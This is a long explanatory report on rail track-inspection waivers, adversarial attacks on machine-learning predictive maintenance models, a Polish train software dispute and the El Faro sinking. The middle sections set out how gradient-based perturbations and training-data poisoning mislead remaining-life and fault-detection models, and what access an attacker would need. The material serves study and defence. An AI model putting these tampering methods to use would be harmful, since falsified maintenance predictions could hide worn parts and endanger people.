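| CSX | 32 months | 2 of 3 |
| Canadian Pacific | 27 months | 2 of 2 |

The phases overstate how far the railroads cut visual inspections, because a railroad could reach a phase without cutting to the lowest number that phase allowed. CSX never tried to go below the legal minimum of two a week, and the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) acknowledges in its decision letter on the waiver that several railroads never went below it. Those railroads' tests could show that machines find geometry defects, but not what happens when inspectors come less often.

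BNSF and Norfolk Southern cut visual inspections to as few as two a month. On BNSF's Chicago to Los Angeles route, the rate of geometry defects fell by 63% between 2020 and a three-month period in 2021, according to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. But BNSF had also increased machine inspections, which should lead to more repairs and so to fewer geometry defects, regardless of how often inspectors visit. Separating the two effects would have required comparing the route with similar lines that had the extra machine runs and kept all their visual inspections. CSX's test came close to providing that comparison, but on a different network.

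No derailments related to track geometry had occurred on any of the test lines by November 2021. This is mildly encouraging, but such derailments are rare enough that a few test lines might have had none anyway. The count also excludes derailments from broken switches or washed-out ballast (the stone under the ties), the kinds that fewer visual inspections would be most likely to cause.

### Refusals, a lawsuit and a new petition

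The FRA gave BNSF a waiver in January 2021. In March 2022 it refused to expand that waiver to more routes and rejected Norfolk Southern's request for one. Crawford (2022), a Republican congressman, complained to the agency that its reasons were inconsistent. In October 2021 it had refused to extend Norfolk Southern's test because more testing was unlikely to produce significant new data, and five months later it rejected the waiver for lack of "conclusive data". The two reasons are more consistent than they appear, because running a test longer does not make it conclusive if it changes two things at once.

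BNSF sued the FRA and won. The court found the agency's reasoning "arbitrary and capricious", according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, and later ordered it to let BNSF expand. Meanwhile, a working group of railroads, unions and officials met 11 times without agreeing on how to use the test results. In October 2024 the FRA proposed requiring machine inspections at least three times a year on busy lines. The proposal described the machines as "not a substitute" for inspectors and kept every visual inspection.

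AAR asked for something different in April 2025. It wanted permission to cut visual inspections from two a week to two a month, and the FRA gave it part of what it asked for:

| | What the railroads asked for | What the FRA granted |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| Machine inspections | At least one a month | At least one a month |
| Response to a geometry defect | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours |
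| Response to a multiclass drop | Within 48 hours | At once |
| Return to full visual inspection | After two consecutive months over a limit | From the next inspection week |

The agency said it chose one visual inspection a week because that was the most common frequency in the tests. It will consider further cuts after reviewing the first year.

A qualified person must review the machine's data, and every exception counts as a defect unless the reviewer judges it an error, such as a false spike in the gauge readings at a frog, where two rails cross. Someone must then verify each defect in the field. The 24 hours start when the reviewer validates the data, not when the train passes over the fault, and the FRA requires only that the review be prompt. Its 2024 proposal would have allowed one hour from when the train passed.

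Railroads must also report every derailment on lines covered by the waiver within 24 hours, however small, and send the FRA monthly data, which the agency has promised to publish. The Transportation Trades Department (2025), a union federation, opposes fewer visual inspections but judged these reporting terms stronger than those of BNSF's earlier waiver.

### How the second inspection comes back

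Each railroad sorts its waiver lines into groups, and each group must stay at or below two limits. One is 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and the other is 0.1 multiclass drops per 100 miles tested:

$$\text{defect rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{defects found}}{\text{miles tested}}$$

Suppose a railroad tests 1,500 miles in a group. It loses the relief at its 31st defect, which raises the defect rate from the allowed 2.0 per 100 miles to 2.07, or at its second multiclass drop, which raises that rate from 0.07 to 0.13. The railroad must calculate both rates by the Saturday after a machine run. If either is over its limit, every line in the group goes back to two visual inspections a week from Sunday until both rates are within their limits again.

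The limits are fairly strict. In the first 11 months of 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration's own survey cars found 8,452 geometry exceptions over 188,146 miles (FRA, 2024). That is about 4.5 per 100 miles, more than twice the limit, although the cars may have covered worse track than the railroads chose for the waiver.

The automatic return also avoids a weakness in the response at East Palestine, where the first alert did not require anyone to stop the train. Under the waiver, no analyst has to decide whether a bad result matters. But the railroad needs enough inspectors, and if it has reassigned them or laid them off, it may have only a day to find replacements.

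How a railroad groups its track greatly affects how easily it loses the relief. In a group with fewer than 1,000 miles tested, a single multiclass drop ends the relief. CSX put all 40 of its subdivisions, or stretches of line, into one group of about 4,516 track miles, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), a summary by the track workers' union. One run over the whole group could find 90 defects without breaking the limit. If, hypothetically, 60 of those were on one 113-mile subdivision, a rate of 53 per 100 miles, CSX could still inspect that subdivision by eye only once a week. If the subdivision were a group of its own, it would lose the relief at its third defect. One advantage of a large group is that a breach restores full inspections everywhere in it, which gives the railroad a strong reason to avoid a breach.

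Extra machine runs can also lower the rate, because retesting repaired track adds miles but few defects. CSX's machines tested 26,730 miles in April 2026, before its waiver began. If all those miles were in the waiver group, the machines covered the group's track almost six times. Repeat runs also find new faults sooner, so the incentive to make them is mostly good.

A railroad could also lower its defect rate without repairing anything, by temporarily reducing the speed limit before the inspection machine arrives and restoring it afterwards. The lower speed puts the track in a lower class with looser limits, so some defects are no longer counted. The FRA explicitly forbids this as data manipulation. But railroads have to show their maintenance records only on request, so the agency would have to suspect a problem before it could confirm one.

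### Faults outside the limits

Both limits apply to rates of geometry defects. If the number of broken switch points doubled while the geometry stayed the same, neither rate would change, and the second visual inspection would not return. A route planner with no term for flooding has the same problem.

Mike Rush of AAR told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Hill, that track geometry shows whether the components are working. When ties rot or ballast shifts, the rails eventually move, and the machine measures the movement. This reasoning holds for gradual decay, provided the movement becomes measurable before it is large enough to derail a train. It doesn't hold for a switch point that breaks or a culvert that washes out between two monthly runs. The Hill also reports that Norfolk Southern says it will still make special inspections after major storms and floods.

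The FRA used a more direct check in BNSF's 2021 waiver, which measured how many defects inspectors found by eye as well as track geometry. The 2025 waiver requires railroads to report visual defects but sets no number that would bring back the second inspection. The agency may still pause any railroad's waiver over safety concerns, such as derailments caused by track. The safeguard against non-geometry faults therefore depends on the agency's judgement, and it may take effect only after an accident.

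Fewer inspections also leave faults in the track for longer. If a visible fault appears at a random time and the next inspector to pass always spots it, the average wait is half the interval between inspections. The wait is 1.75 days with two evenly spaced inspections a week and 3.5 days with one. Under the railroads' original request, it would have been more than seven days. The average wait for a monthly machine run is about 15 days, so inspectors may find a large geometry fault before the next machine run.

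Counting the faults that inspectors find would not reveal this delay. If every fault stays in place until someone finds it, inspectors will find about as many each month whether they come once or twice a week, but with weekly inspections trains will run over each fault for longer before it is found. Union Pacific's early figures fit this pattern. According to the track inspection page of the union BMWED, the railroad's inspectors found 645 defects in the baseline data and about 610 in the first month under the waiver. Two months are too few to prove anything, but a steady count is not good evidence that the change is harmless.

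Some evidence also comes from an accident in September 2021, when an Amtrak passenger train derailed on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, killing three people and injuring 49. Larsen and Titus, two Democratic members of Congress, opposed the railroads' request in a letter that quotes the NTSB's conclusion that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". Under the waiver, inspectors still examine the track in person, but half as often.

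### Comparing 4.54 with 0.01

The most striking figures in the railroads' favour come from BNSF's own observations, cited by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2023). Manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, and automated inspection found 4.54. The Associated Press attributes the higher figure to the combination of machines and reduced visual inspections on the test lines.

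The rates of 4.54 defects per 100 miles for machines and 0.01 for human inspectors almost certainly cover only geometry defects, the one kind the machines were built to find. BNSF's inspectors found 2,560 defects of all kinds on its southern waiver lines in the first month of reduced inspections. At 0.01 per 100 miles, they would have had to travel 25.6 million miles to find that many, covering all the track in BNSF's waiver, north and south, more than a thousand times.

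Dividing by miles favours the machine further. Suppose one defect appears each month on 100 miles of track, and an inspector and a machine would both be certain to find it. A machine that runs once a month finds 1 defect per 100 miles. An inspector who covers the track twice a week travels nearly 900 miles a month to find the same defect, so the inspector's rate is about 0.11 per 100 miles. This difference in inspection frequency accounts for a factor of nearly nine in the ratio of 454. Much of the rest probably reflects a real difference in detection, because the machine can detect small deviations that nobody would notice from a moving truck.

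Automated inspection finds more defects, but it is not necessarily more accurate. According to the union's summary of CSX's notice to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), staff could not confirm 33% of the machine's defects when they went to look. Some of these were presumably false alarms, but others may have been real, since the machine measures track under the weight of a train and the rails can spring back afterwards. An earlier FRA-sponsored study, which measured each method's sensitivity in a way that accounts for false alarms, found no overall difference between automated geometry inspection and visual inspection from a road-rail vehicle.

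Other estimates of how many more defects automated inspection finds vary so widely that they probably depend on how people counted. AAR cites a test in which it found 200 times as many defects as visual inspection, while the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology, gives a figure of more than ten times for some pilots.

The union's figures have the opposite bias. Its page compares every kind of defect that people find with the geometry defects that machines find:

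| Data | Found by people | Of these, geometry | Found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF, before the waiver | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, before the waiver | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX, April 2026, before the waiver | 252 | 0 | 60 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | Not given | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | About 610 | Not given | 90 |

Automated inspection found more geometry defects than people did on all three railroads, but it did not cover other types of defect. BMWED also maintains that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects. That percentage too must depend heavily on what one counts, since geometry defects made up just 2% of what BNSF's inspectors found.

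In the BNSF data, inspectors found at least 42 multiclass drops in the geometry, and the machines found 10. The inspectors may have found theirs between machine runs, or on crossovers between tracks, which the waiver does not require machines to cover. The waiver's limits appear to count only defects found by machines. If so, dozens of severe defects would not count towards restoring the second inspection, even though they are the kind the limits are meant to control.

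### Would inspectors' time go somewhere better?

Railroads never needed a waiver to use these machines. All the large railroads already used them, and the FRA noted in 2024 that they were doing so at least as often as its proposed rule would require. Jared Cassity of the rail union SMART-TD made this point when the agency announced its decision, and called the waiver a way to cut staff (Lassen, 2025, *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*). The machines' benefits are therefore a weak argument for fewer visual inspections. Evidence that inspectors can do something more useful with the time would be a better argument.

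The railroads plan to have inspectors spend more time on switches and other equipment that needs a close look, and they expect fewer injuries if people spend less time on the track. Norfolk Southern (2025), citing the FRA's own data, told the agency that visual defects fell as the railroad's test progressed. Inspectors may have had time to get more faults repaired, or faults may have been building up, at least for a while, between less frequent visits. The unions reply that frequent visits matter because an inspector who sees the same track twice a week notices small changes and can spot several minor faults that together might derail a train.

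The waiver could help settle this because railroads can volunteer data on earlier detection, injuries and efficiency. CSX declined to provide that data, so its results cannot support claims about those effects.

### Since March 2026

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF followed on its southern lines on 5 April. CSX started on 1 July, on routes including most of its lines along the Interstate 95 corridor, and BNSF added its northern lines on 5 July. By BMWED's count, the waiver then covered nearly a third of the track of the largest US railroads.

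The early reports also showed gaps in machine coverage at both Union Pacific and BNSF, and the union says the FRA had to make sure neither railroad cut visual inspections where the machines had not run often enough. The union also objects that the railroads submitted summaries instead of the full measurements, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check. *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026), an article on the World Socialist Web Site, which strongly opposes the waiver, cites a CSX inspector who described a similar gap. The inspector said that dispatchers send the measuring trains down the same tracks every time and that two tracks in the inspector's territory never get one. If CSX includes those tracks in its waiver, it will have to start measuring them, because the monthly requirement applies to every main track and siding.

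Some members of Congress want to end the experiment. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* would require two visual inspections a week on main lines of class 3 and above. The World Socialist Web Site reported in June that the House had added an amendment with this requirement to its transport bill. A separate bill, the Secure Tracks Act, would do much the same.

Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August on lines that include its route through Altoona, Pennsylvania. Trains derailed just west of the city on 11 August and 23 October, after two earlier derailments there in the same year. The railroad says it has not reduced visual inspections in the region and uses the machines there only as an addition, according to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). If so, neither the derailments nor a good safety record there would show whether the waiver is safe. In its decision letter,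 the FRA rules out using data from a railroad that keeps its full visual inspections as evidence that others can safely cut theirs.

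## Experiments that falsify predictions of remaining machine life

A predictive maintenance model can also go wrong because someone deliberately altered its input, which nobody tried to do with the detectors on the line to East Palestine or the machines that measure track. Researchers have been testing this in the laboratory since at least 2020. In a typical experiment, they change the sensor readings slightly and measure how much the model's estimate of remaining useful life changes. All the models tested use machine learning.

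### Simulated engines and real trucks

Most of the experiments on remaining useful life use simulated NASA data on turbofan engines, the type that powers airliners. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008) describe the simulation in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*. They made each engine lose airflow and efficiency at an exponential rate, from a random starting level of wear, and calculated what its sensors would read. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* presents the engines as a fleet of one type, each with an undisclosed amount of normal wear at the start.

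A model learns from records that run until the engine fails. For records that stop earlier, it has to estimate how many operating cycles (roughly, flights) the engine had left at the last reading (*Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, 2026). The simplest part of the data has one operating condition and one kind of fault, while the hardest has six conditions and two kinds of fault (NASA, 2022). A newer set of nine engines, the *Run to Failure Simulation Under Real Flight Conditions Dataset*, uses flight conditions recorded aboard a commercial jet, but the engine wear is still simulated.

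The basic weakness probably also affects models for trucks, wagons and ships, because it comes from how the models calculate their answers rather than from anything specific to jet engines. But the size of the errors does not carry over, because every training engine in the simulation runs to failure. Real maintenance data contain few such cases, as *SurvCF(t)* (2026) points out, since operators usually repair or replace a part first. A model for trucks is therefore trained on far fewer examples of a part's last days.

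The simulated wear is also unusually regular. According to *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026), a common wear signal rises steadily and fairly predictably in a bearing or gear under constant load. A ship's main engine on a long crossing may run under nearly constant load, but a truck that climbs a pass fully loaded and returns empty does not. Most freight wagons have no sensors, so an attacker would have to interfere with wayside detectors or the railroad's database.

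Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) published the Scania truck records in *SCANIA Component X dataset*, partly because real data of this kind are scarce. None of the attack experiments described here used them. The models that Dimidov and colleagues trained on those records had a balanced accuracy of about 25%, meaning that on average they correctly identified a quarter of the trucks at each of five wear levels, compared with 20% for guessing. An attacker has less accuracy to destroy in such a model, but its operator would also find it harder to distinguish tampering from ordinary errors.

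### How a small change moves a prediction

Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its error. It uses a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error changes as each number changes. The same calculation, applied to the inputs, can show whether a slightly higher or lower value for each sensor reading would make the prediction worse.

An adversarial perturbation uses this information. The standard formula, called the fast gradient sign method, comes from research on image recognition:

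$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original set of readings, $x'$ is the altered set, $y$ is the correct answer and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $J$ measures the model's error, and $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the readings. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient for each reading, so every reading moves by the same small amount, $\varepsilon$, in the direction that increases the error.

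Small changes to a model's inputs can have a large combined effect because there are many inputs. Suppose a model uses readings from 14 sensors over 80 cycles, or 1,120 readings, and altering any one reading moves the prediction by 0.01 cycles. The prediction moves by about 11 cycles if all the alterations push it the same way, but typically by only about 0.3 cycles if their directions are random, because most of them cancel out. Real models are more complicated. Mode and Hoque (2020) say in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* that even small random noise greatly disturbed the predictions in their earlier work.

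The formula increases the error without regard to its direction. If the model's error measure is the squared difference from the correct answer, as is common, the formula raises an estimate that is already too high and lowers one that is already too low. These two results have very different consequences for maintenance.

### How far the errors grew

Mode and Hoque believed theirs was the first study of adversarial perturbations against models that predict remaining life. They trained three kinds of neural network on the simplest turbofan data. Two, an LSTM and a GRU, process readings in sequence and retain information from earlier cycles. The third, a CNN, detects short patterns in the readings. They tested the networks on 37 engines, each with at least 150 cycles of data.

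The researchers altered readings by up to 0.3 on a normalised scale, first in one step and then in 100 smaller steps, recalculating the gradient at each one. The table gives the root-mean-square error in cycles, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight. The two middle columns are calculated from the percentage increases in the paper.

| Model | Unaltered readings | One step | Many small steps | Many small steps, using another model's gradient |
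|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.9 | 26 | 39 | 30 to 31 |
| LSTM | 5.8 | 19 | 32 | 20 to 28 |
| GRU | 5.8 | 17 | 32 | 19 to 24 |

The last column shows transfer, in which readings altered to mislead one model also mislead another. Transfer matters because an attacker who can't obtain the operator's model could train a similar one. In this study, transferred attacks were somewhat less effective, but the errors were still at least three times as large as normal.

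Whether 0.3 is a small change depends on how the readings were scaled. If the unit is a standard deviation, a shift of 0.3 is well within most sensors' ordinary variation. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the shift is nearly a third of a sensor's range, and a technician might notice it on a chart. Mode and Hoque chose 0.3 to be hard to detect, and argue that such changes often stay within the sensors' normal limits.

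*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, 2021) tested smaller changes on real measurements, though from a laboratory motor. The measurements were vibration records from bearings in which other researchers had deliberately made small faults. The models classified the bearings' condition rather than predicting remaining life, labelling each tenth of a second of vibration as a healthy bearing or a fault in the ball, the inner ring or the outer ring.

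The attacker in this experiment knew which features the model used and had similar training data, but did not know which type of model it was. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi trained a separate neural network, used its gradient to alter the data, and gave the result to seven other models. Their performance is measured by the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

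At the largest change, 0.05, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees) fell from a perfect score of 1 to 0.83, a single decision tree from 1 to 0.91 and a small neural network from 1 to 0.95. Quadratic discriminant analysis, an older statistical method, fell from 0.96 to 0.52. Only the k-nearest neighbours model, which compares each sample with the most similar ones on record, lost no accuracy.

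The experiment altered 12 summary figures calculated from the vibration signal, such as its peak and average strength, rather than the signal itself. Some of these figures depend on one another. The crest factor, for example, is the peak divided by the average strength, so changing all three separately can produce a combination that no vibration could cause. An operator who recalculated the figures from the raw signal might detect the tampering.

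Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2022), in *RES-HD*, tested the same idea on the same bearing data, using sequences of sensor readings and larger changes of 0.1. Data altered to mislead one neural network also misled eight others. On average, their accuracy had been 1.4 to 2.8 times as high before the attack as it was afterwards. The models most like the attacker's did worst because they contained the same kind of pattern-finding layers. Choosing an unusual model may therefore give an operator some protection, at least until an attacker learns which model it is.

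*Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) confirms the weakness on another machine and a more recent type of network. The researchers tested models on about 1,000 hours of data from a small hydrogen fuel cell on a test bench. Their best model was a transformer, a network that weighs the relevance of each part of its input to the others. In one example, changes of no more than 0.03 on a normalised scale raised its error about tenfold, from 0.0012 to 0.0125, and cut the share of variation it explained from 99.5% to 48.4%.

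This result is closer to a worst case than to an average, because Hu and colleagues looked for starting points where the model was especially sensitive and then searched for the most damaging change near them. They call the method "black-box", meaning that it needs no knowledge of the model's inner workings, but they choose the starting points using the model's gradient, which an outsider would not normally have. They kept the altered readings within physical limits, so a simple alarm for impossible values would not have caught them.

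### Why an overestimate is more dangerous

Suppose a part has 20 cycles left, and the operator repairs any part with a predicted life below 30. An accurate model predicts 20, so the part goes to the workshop. If an attacker's altered readings add 15 cycles, the prediction becomes 35 and the repair waits. If the shift stays at +15, the prediction drops below 30 only when the part has 14 cycles left, so the operator gets 14 cycles' notice instead of 29. If a spare takes 20 cycles to arrive, the old part may fail first.

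After a shift of −15, a part with 40 cycles left appears to have 25, and the operator repairs it too early. This wastes workshop time and some of the part's life, but a mechanic sees the part and can report that it was in better condition than the model predicted. After a shift of +15, nobody inspects the part, so the error may remain hidden until the part fails.

Even without an attacker, errors can be nearly this large. A turbofan model in *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) had a root-mean-square error of 13.3 cycles on the simplest data and 15.7 on the hardest. If errors of 13.3 cycles followed a bell curve around the true value, the model would predict 30 or more cycles for about 23% of parts with 20 cycles left. Adding 15 cycles to every prediction would raise that share to about 65%. Models tend to be more accurate close to failure, which would lower the 23% and raise the 65%.

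The operator could allow for a shift of 15 cycles by repairing parts when their predicted remaining life falls below 45 cycles instead of 30. This would bring many sound parts into the workshop early, and a larger shift would still leave some worn parts above the threshold.

Researchers' scoring rules penalize overestimates of remaining life more than underestimates, but the size of the difference varies. NASA's usual penalty for turbofan predictions is $e^{d/10}-1$ for an overestimate of $d$ cycles and $e^{d/13}-1$ for an underestimate, so an error of 15 cycles adds 3.5 points to the penalty if it is too high and 2.2 if it is too low. The fuel-cell score that Hu and colleagues used is stricter: a prediction loses half its score if it is 5% too high or 20% too low. In the Scania competition, the smallest penalty for underestimating a truck's wear, and so overestimating its remaining life,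 was 20 times the largest penalty for the opposite error. The turbofan penalty seems too mild for a part whose failure could injure someone.

The published attacks provide little evidence about overestimates. The 2020 study's main measure is root-mean-square error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Mode and Hoque give an example of an overestimate, but their figures are unreliable. They describe a rise from 125 to 176 as 14%, though it is 41%, and give different engine numbers for the same example. Their example of an underestimate, from 132 to 97, is consistent.

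The bearing study offers clearer evidence for the opposite conclusion. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi published full results for three models at a change of 0.03. Each model received nearly 3,700 altered samples from faulty bearings. The random forest classified 3 of them as healthy, the neural network 4 and the decision tree 1. The random forest did much worse on healthy bearings, classifying 498 of 658 as having a ball fault. So this attack caused many false alarms and some confusion between types of fault, but almost no missed failures.

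That is only partly reassuring, because the attack aimed to cause any error rather than to make faulty bearings look healthy. The faults were also distinct and made with a tool, whereas a bearing in service may spend weeks between healthy and faulty. An attacker who wanted failures to be missed would presumably target those uncertain cases.

A person who reads a prediction may doubt it, especially if the driver has reported a noise. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) found that false readings can affect an AI agent's maintenance decision as well as the prediction.

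### A check for remaining life that rises

Worn parts do not repair themselves, so an operator can compare each new prediction of remaining life with the previous one and investigate any increase that did not follow a repair. If the part in the example had a predicted life of 21 cycles yesterday and 35 today, the check would raise an alert. The operator does not need to know anything about the model or the attack, and the check also catches some ordinary sensor faults.

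The check needs a tolerance because predictions vary a little even when nobody has tampered with them. A tolerance of 2 cycles may trigger alerts every day, but a tolerance of 15 would miss the jump from 21 to 35. The right value depends on how much the predictions vary from one cycle to the next. This variation is usually smaller than their total error, since a model that overestimates an engine's remaining life today will probably overestimate it tomorrow.

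A falsified prediction can stay flat instead of rising. In one of Mode and Hoque's tests, the GRU's prediction for an engine stayed almost constant until cycle 104 or 129, depending on the method of attack, and then began to fall. A check that looks only for rises would have missed this, and the engine would have looked healthy as it wore out. A stricter check would also require the prediction to fall by about one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. But many turbofan models cap their predictions, often at about 125 cycles, because a new engine shows little sign of when it will fail, so their predictions are normally flat early in an engine's life.

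An attacker who is present from the first reading is even harder to detect, because the check has no earlier, untampered prediction to compare with. The same is true after a gap in the data.

Some rises in predicted remaining life are genuine. The operator may have replaced the part without recording it, particularly if another company did the work. A truck may have moved to lighter duties, so its parts will last longer. Dimidov and colleagues mention that changes in how a vehicle is used can alter the trends in its data. A false drop in a wear counter, like those in the Scania data, could also cause a rise without any attack, because a model given a lower reading may predict a longer life.

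The check also ignores predictions that fall too fast, so an attacker could still cause false alarms. A single false alarm is less dangerous, but enough of them could lead an operator to ignore the model or stop using it.

Operators can also try to make the model more resistant to attack. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi altered 20% of the training data in the same way as the attack and retrained the models. The lowest F1 score under attack rose from 0.52 to 0.9, though the random forest still lost about 0.1, compared with 0.17 before retraining. Mode and Hoque were more sceptical of this approach, citing research that found it inefficient against such attacks. The two positions are compatible, because the bearing models were tested only against the kind of alteration used in their training. A different kind of attack might have been more effective.

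According to *INTARG* (2026), a paper on energy forecasting, defences for models of this type often involve a trade-off between resistance to attack, ordinary accuracy and computing time. A carrier may decide that protection against an attack that may never come does not justify lower accuracy every day. An independent check, such as a mechanic measuring a sample of parts that the model rates as sound, takes labour but leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. It would also find overestimates that were not caused by an attacker.

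### What access an attacker would need

To carry out the attacks in these experiments, someone would have to change the readings between the sensors and the model. They would also need the model, or enough similar data to train a substitute. The bearing researchers could use a public dataset, but a carrier's failure records are usually private. However, a supplier may sell the same model to many carriers, any of which might be able to study it.

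The attacker would also usually need to maintain access for some time. The turbofan models took up to 100 cycles of data as input, and someone who controlled only the newest reading of an 80-cycle record would control about 1% of the input. Control of the central database would be much more useful because it holds the whole record. But a person with that access might not need an adversarial perturbation, because they could change the prediction or delete the alert. Subtle changes make sense mainly when the operator has other checks that would detect a crude one.

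Mode and Hoque imagined an attacker connecting a device to an aircraft's internal network, and cited a US government alert that some aircraft networks might be vulnerable to this. Trucks have a similar network, which the telematics unit reads. In 2016, Burakova and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who had physical access to a heavy truck and a school bus, connected to the vehicles' internal networks. They reported in *Truck Hacking* that false messages could accelerate a moving truck and disable its engine brake.

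Later research showed that attackers do not always need physical access. In 2024, Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily of Colorado State University studied electronic logging devices, which record US truck drivers' hours and connect to the truck's network. They took over one device wirelessly from a nearby moving car and used it to slow the truck. They also warned that malicious software could spread from one truck's device to another's.

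Neither team tried to change a maintenance prediction, and doing so would take more than sending a few false messages. But their work suggests that the first step, getting false data onto a truck's network, is realistic. Since the same access can affect the engine directly, a carrier has good reason to secure these devices whether or not it uses predictive maintenance.

An attacker could also tamper with the data before training. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) considers this form of data poisoning in a model that finds faults in a power grid. It assumes an attacker who can reach the training data or the supply chain and may want to suppress genuine alarms. A carrier that buys a finished model is unlikely to detect such tampering because it never sees the training data.

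None of the studies discussed here reports an attack on a maintenance model in service, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. If altered readings hid a worn bearing, it would look like an ordinary missed failure, and an investigator would find the cause only if the operator had kept the original readings. Even so, these attacks are probably not among most carriers' most urgent security problems, because an attacker who wanted to stop a carrier's trucks would have easier ways, such as ransomware.

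### The dispute over Newag's trains

A Polish case involves a more ordinary motive and a different kind of software, the hand-written rules that control passenger trains made by Newag. In 2022, several of these trains would not start after SPS, an independent workshop, had serviced them for a regional operator. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find out why.

In December 2023, the group reported that the trains' software contained conditions that could disable them. The researchers said that one condition applied when a train had stood for days at certain locations, including the workshops of Newag's competitors, and that others depended on dates or on the replacement of particular components. Newag denies putting any such functions in its software and has called the accusation a smear by its competitors. It has sued the researchers and SPS.

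If the researchers are right, the trains were mechanically fit to run but their software kept them from running. That would be closer to a deliberate false alarm than to a missed failure. It would also have come from a supplier entitled to install software on the trains, not from an intruder. An operator that protects its data only against outsiders would have no defence against this.

The cryptographic hashes that the NSA and its partners recommend could help with part of such a dispute. If the operator records a hash of the software when a train is delivered, it can later show whether anyone has changed the code. A matching hash would not show that the original software was free of hidden conditions. To check for those, the operator would need the right to have an independent expert examine the code, and that right is much easier to obtain before signing the purchase contract than after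 a train has stopped working.

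## Ships routed on wrong data: El Faro and MSC Antonia

A ship's route can go wrong because of faulty outside information, such as a storm forecast or a satellite positioning signal. The cargo ship El Faro sank in 2015 after its captain relied on storm positions that were hours out of date. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in 2025, possibly because false satellite signals misled its crew.

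### Old storm positions on a new map

El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, on the evening of 29 September 2015, bound for San Juan, Puerto Rico. It sailed close to the centre of Hurricane Joaquin, lost propulsion and sank near the Bahamas on the morning of 1 October. All 33 people aboard died. Ten months later a salvage team recovered the ship's voyage data recorder, which held 26 hours of data and bridge conversations. Investigators used these to establish what the officers knew and when, as described in the NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017).

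The captain preferred to get his weather from the Bon Voyage System (BVS), a program that drew storms, winds and waves on a map. Its supplier emailed the ship a new file every six hours, with storm positions from the US National Hurricane Center, which issued its advisories at almost the same times. The supplier stopped adding storm data 20 to 25 minutes before each delivery, and the centre often published after that cut-off. When it did, a file sent at 11 pm contained the advisory from about 5 pm.

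A second delay occurred on board because the files went only to the captain's email address, and he had to download each one and forward it to the bridge. He usually did this within an hour or so, but the file sent late on 30 September waited until 4:45 the next morning. The ages in this table are calculated from times in the accident report.

| File sent | Captain downloaded it | Storm data issued | Age at download |
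|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Sept, 5:02 pm | 6:37 pm | 10:35 am | 8 h 2 min |
| 29 Sept, 11:02 pm | 11:29 pm | 4:51 pm | 6 h 38 min |
| 30 Sept, 5:02 am | 6:08 am | 4:51 pm the day before | 13 h 17 min |
| 30 Sept, 11:02 am | 11:24 am | 6:34 am | 4 h 50 min |
| 30 Sept, 5:02 pm | 5:47 pm | 10:53 am | 6 h 54 min |
| 30 Sept, 11:02 pm | 4:45 am the next day | 4:49 pm | 11 h 56 min |
| 1 Oct, 5:02 am | 6:09 am | 10:49 pm the day before | 7 h 20 min |

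Each time the captain downloaded a file, the hurricane centre had already issued a newer advisory. The oldest data resulted from a fault at the supplier, which sent the same storm track twice. The repeated track was more than 13 hours old when the captain and chief mate looked at it. Sixteen minutes after downloading it, they made their first course change, a slight turn to the south that the captain called a "good little diversion".

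An old file still contained a forecast for the next few days, so the map showed where the storm had been expected to go. It was wrong because the file lacked later revisions to the forecast, and Joaquin was hard to predict. On the morning of 30 September, the captain expected to pass 65 nautical miles south of the storm. That night, the third mate used a new advisory to calculate that the ship would pass 22 nautical miles from the centre.

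### Fresher information on the bridge

The third mate's advisory had come from Sat-C, a satellite terminal on the bridge that usually printed each advisory within minutes of its release. Sat-C advisories gave the storm's position as text coordinates, which the officers had to plot by hand. BVS was easier to read, which may be why the captain preferred it.

The NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, an illustrated digest of the investigation, lists several other sources of weather information. The crew had satellite radio and, for part of the voyage, the Weather Channel. A Coast Guard aircraft twice broadcast hurricane warnings. The captain of a sister ship, El Yunque, emailed that he had recorded a 100-knot gust as he passed the storm, though investigators could not verify this. The BVS supplier also offered an update with the current advisory about half an hour after each main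 file, but only on request, and no one had requested it for El Faro.

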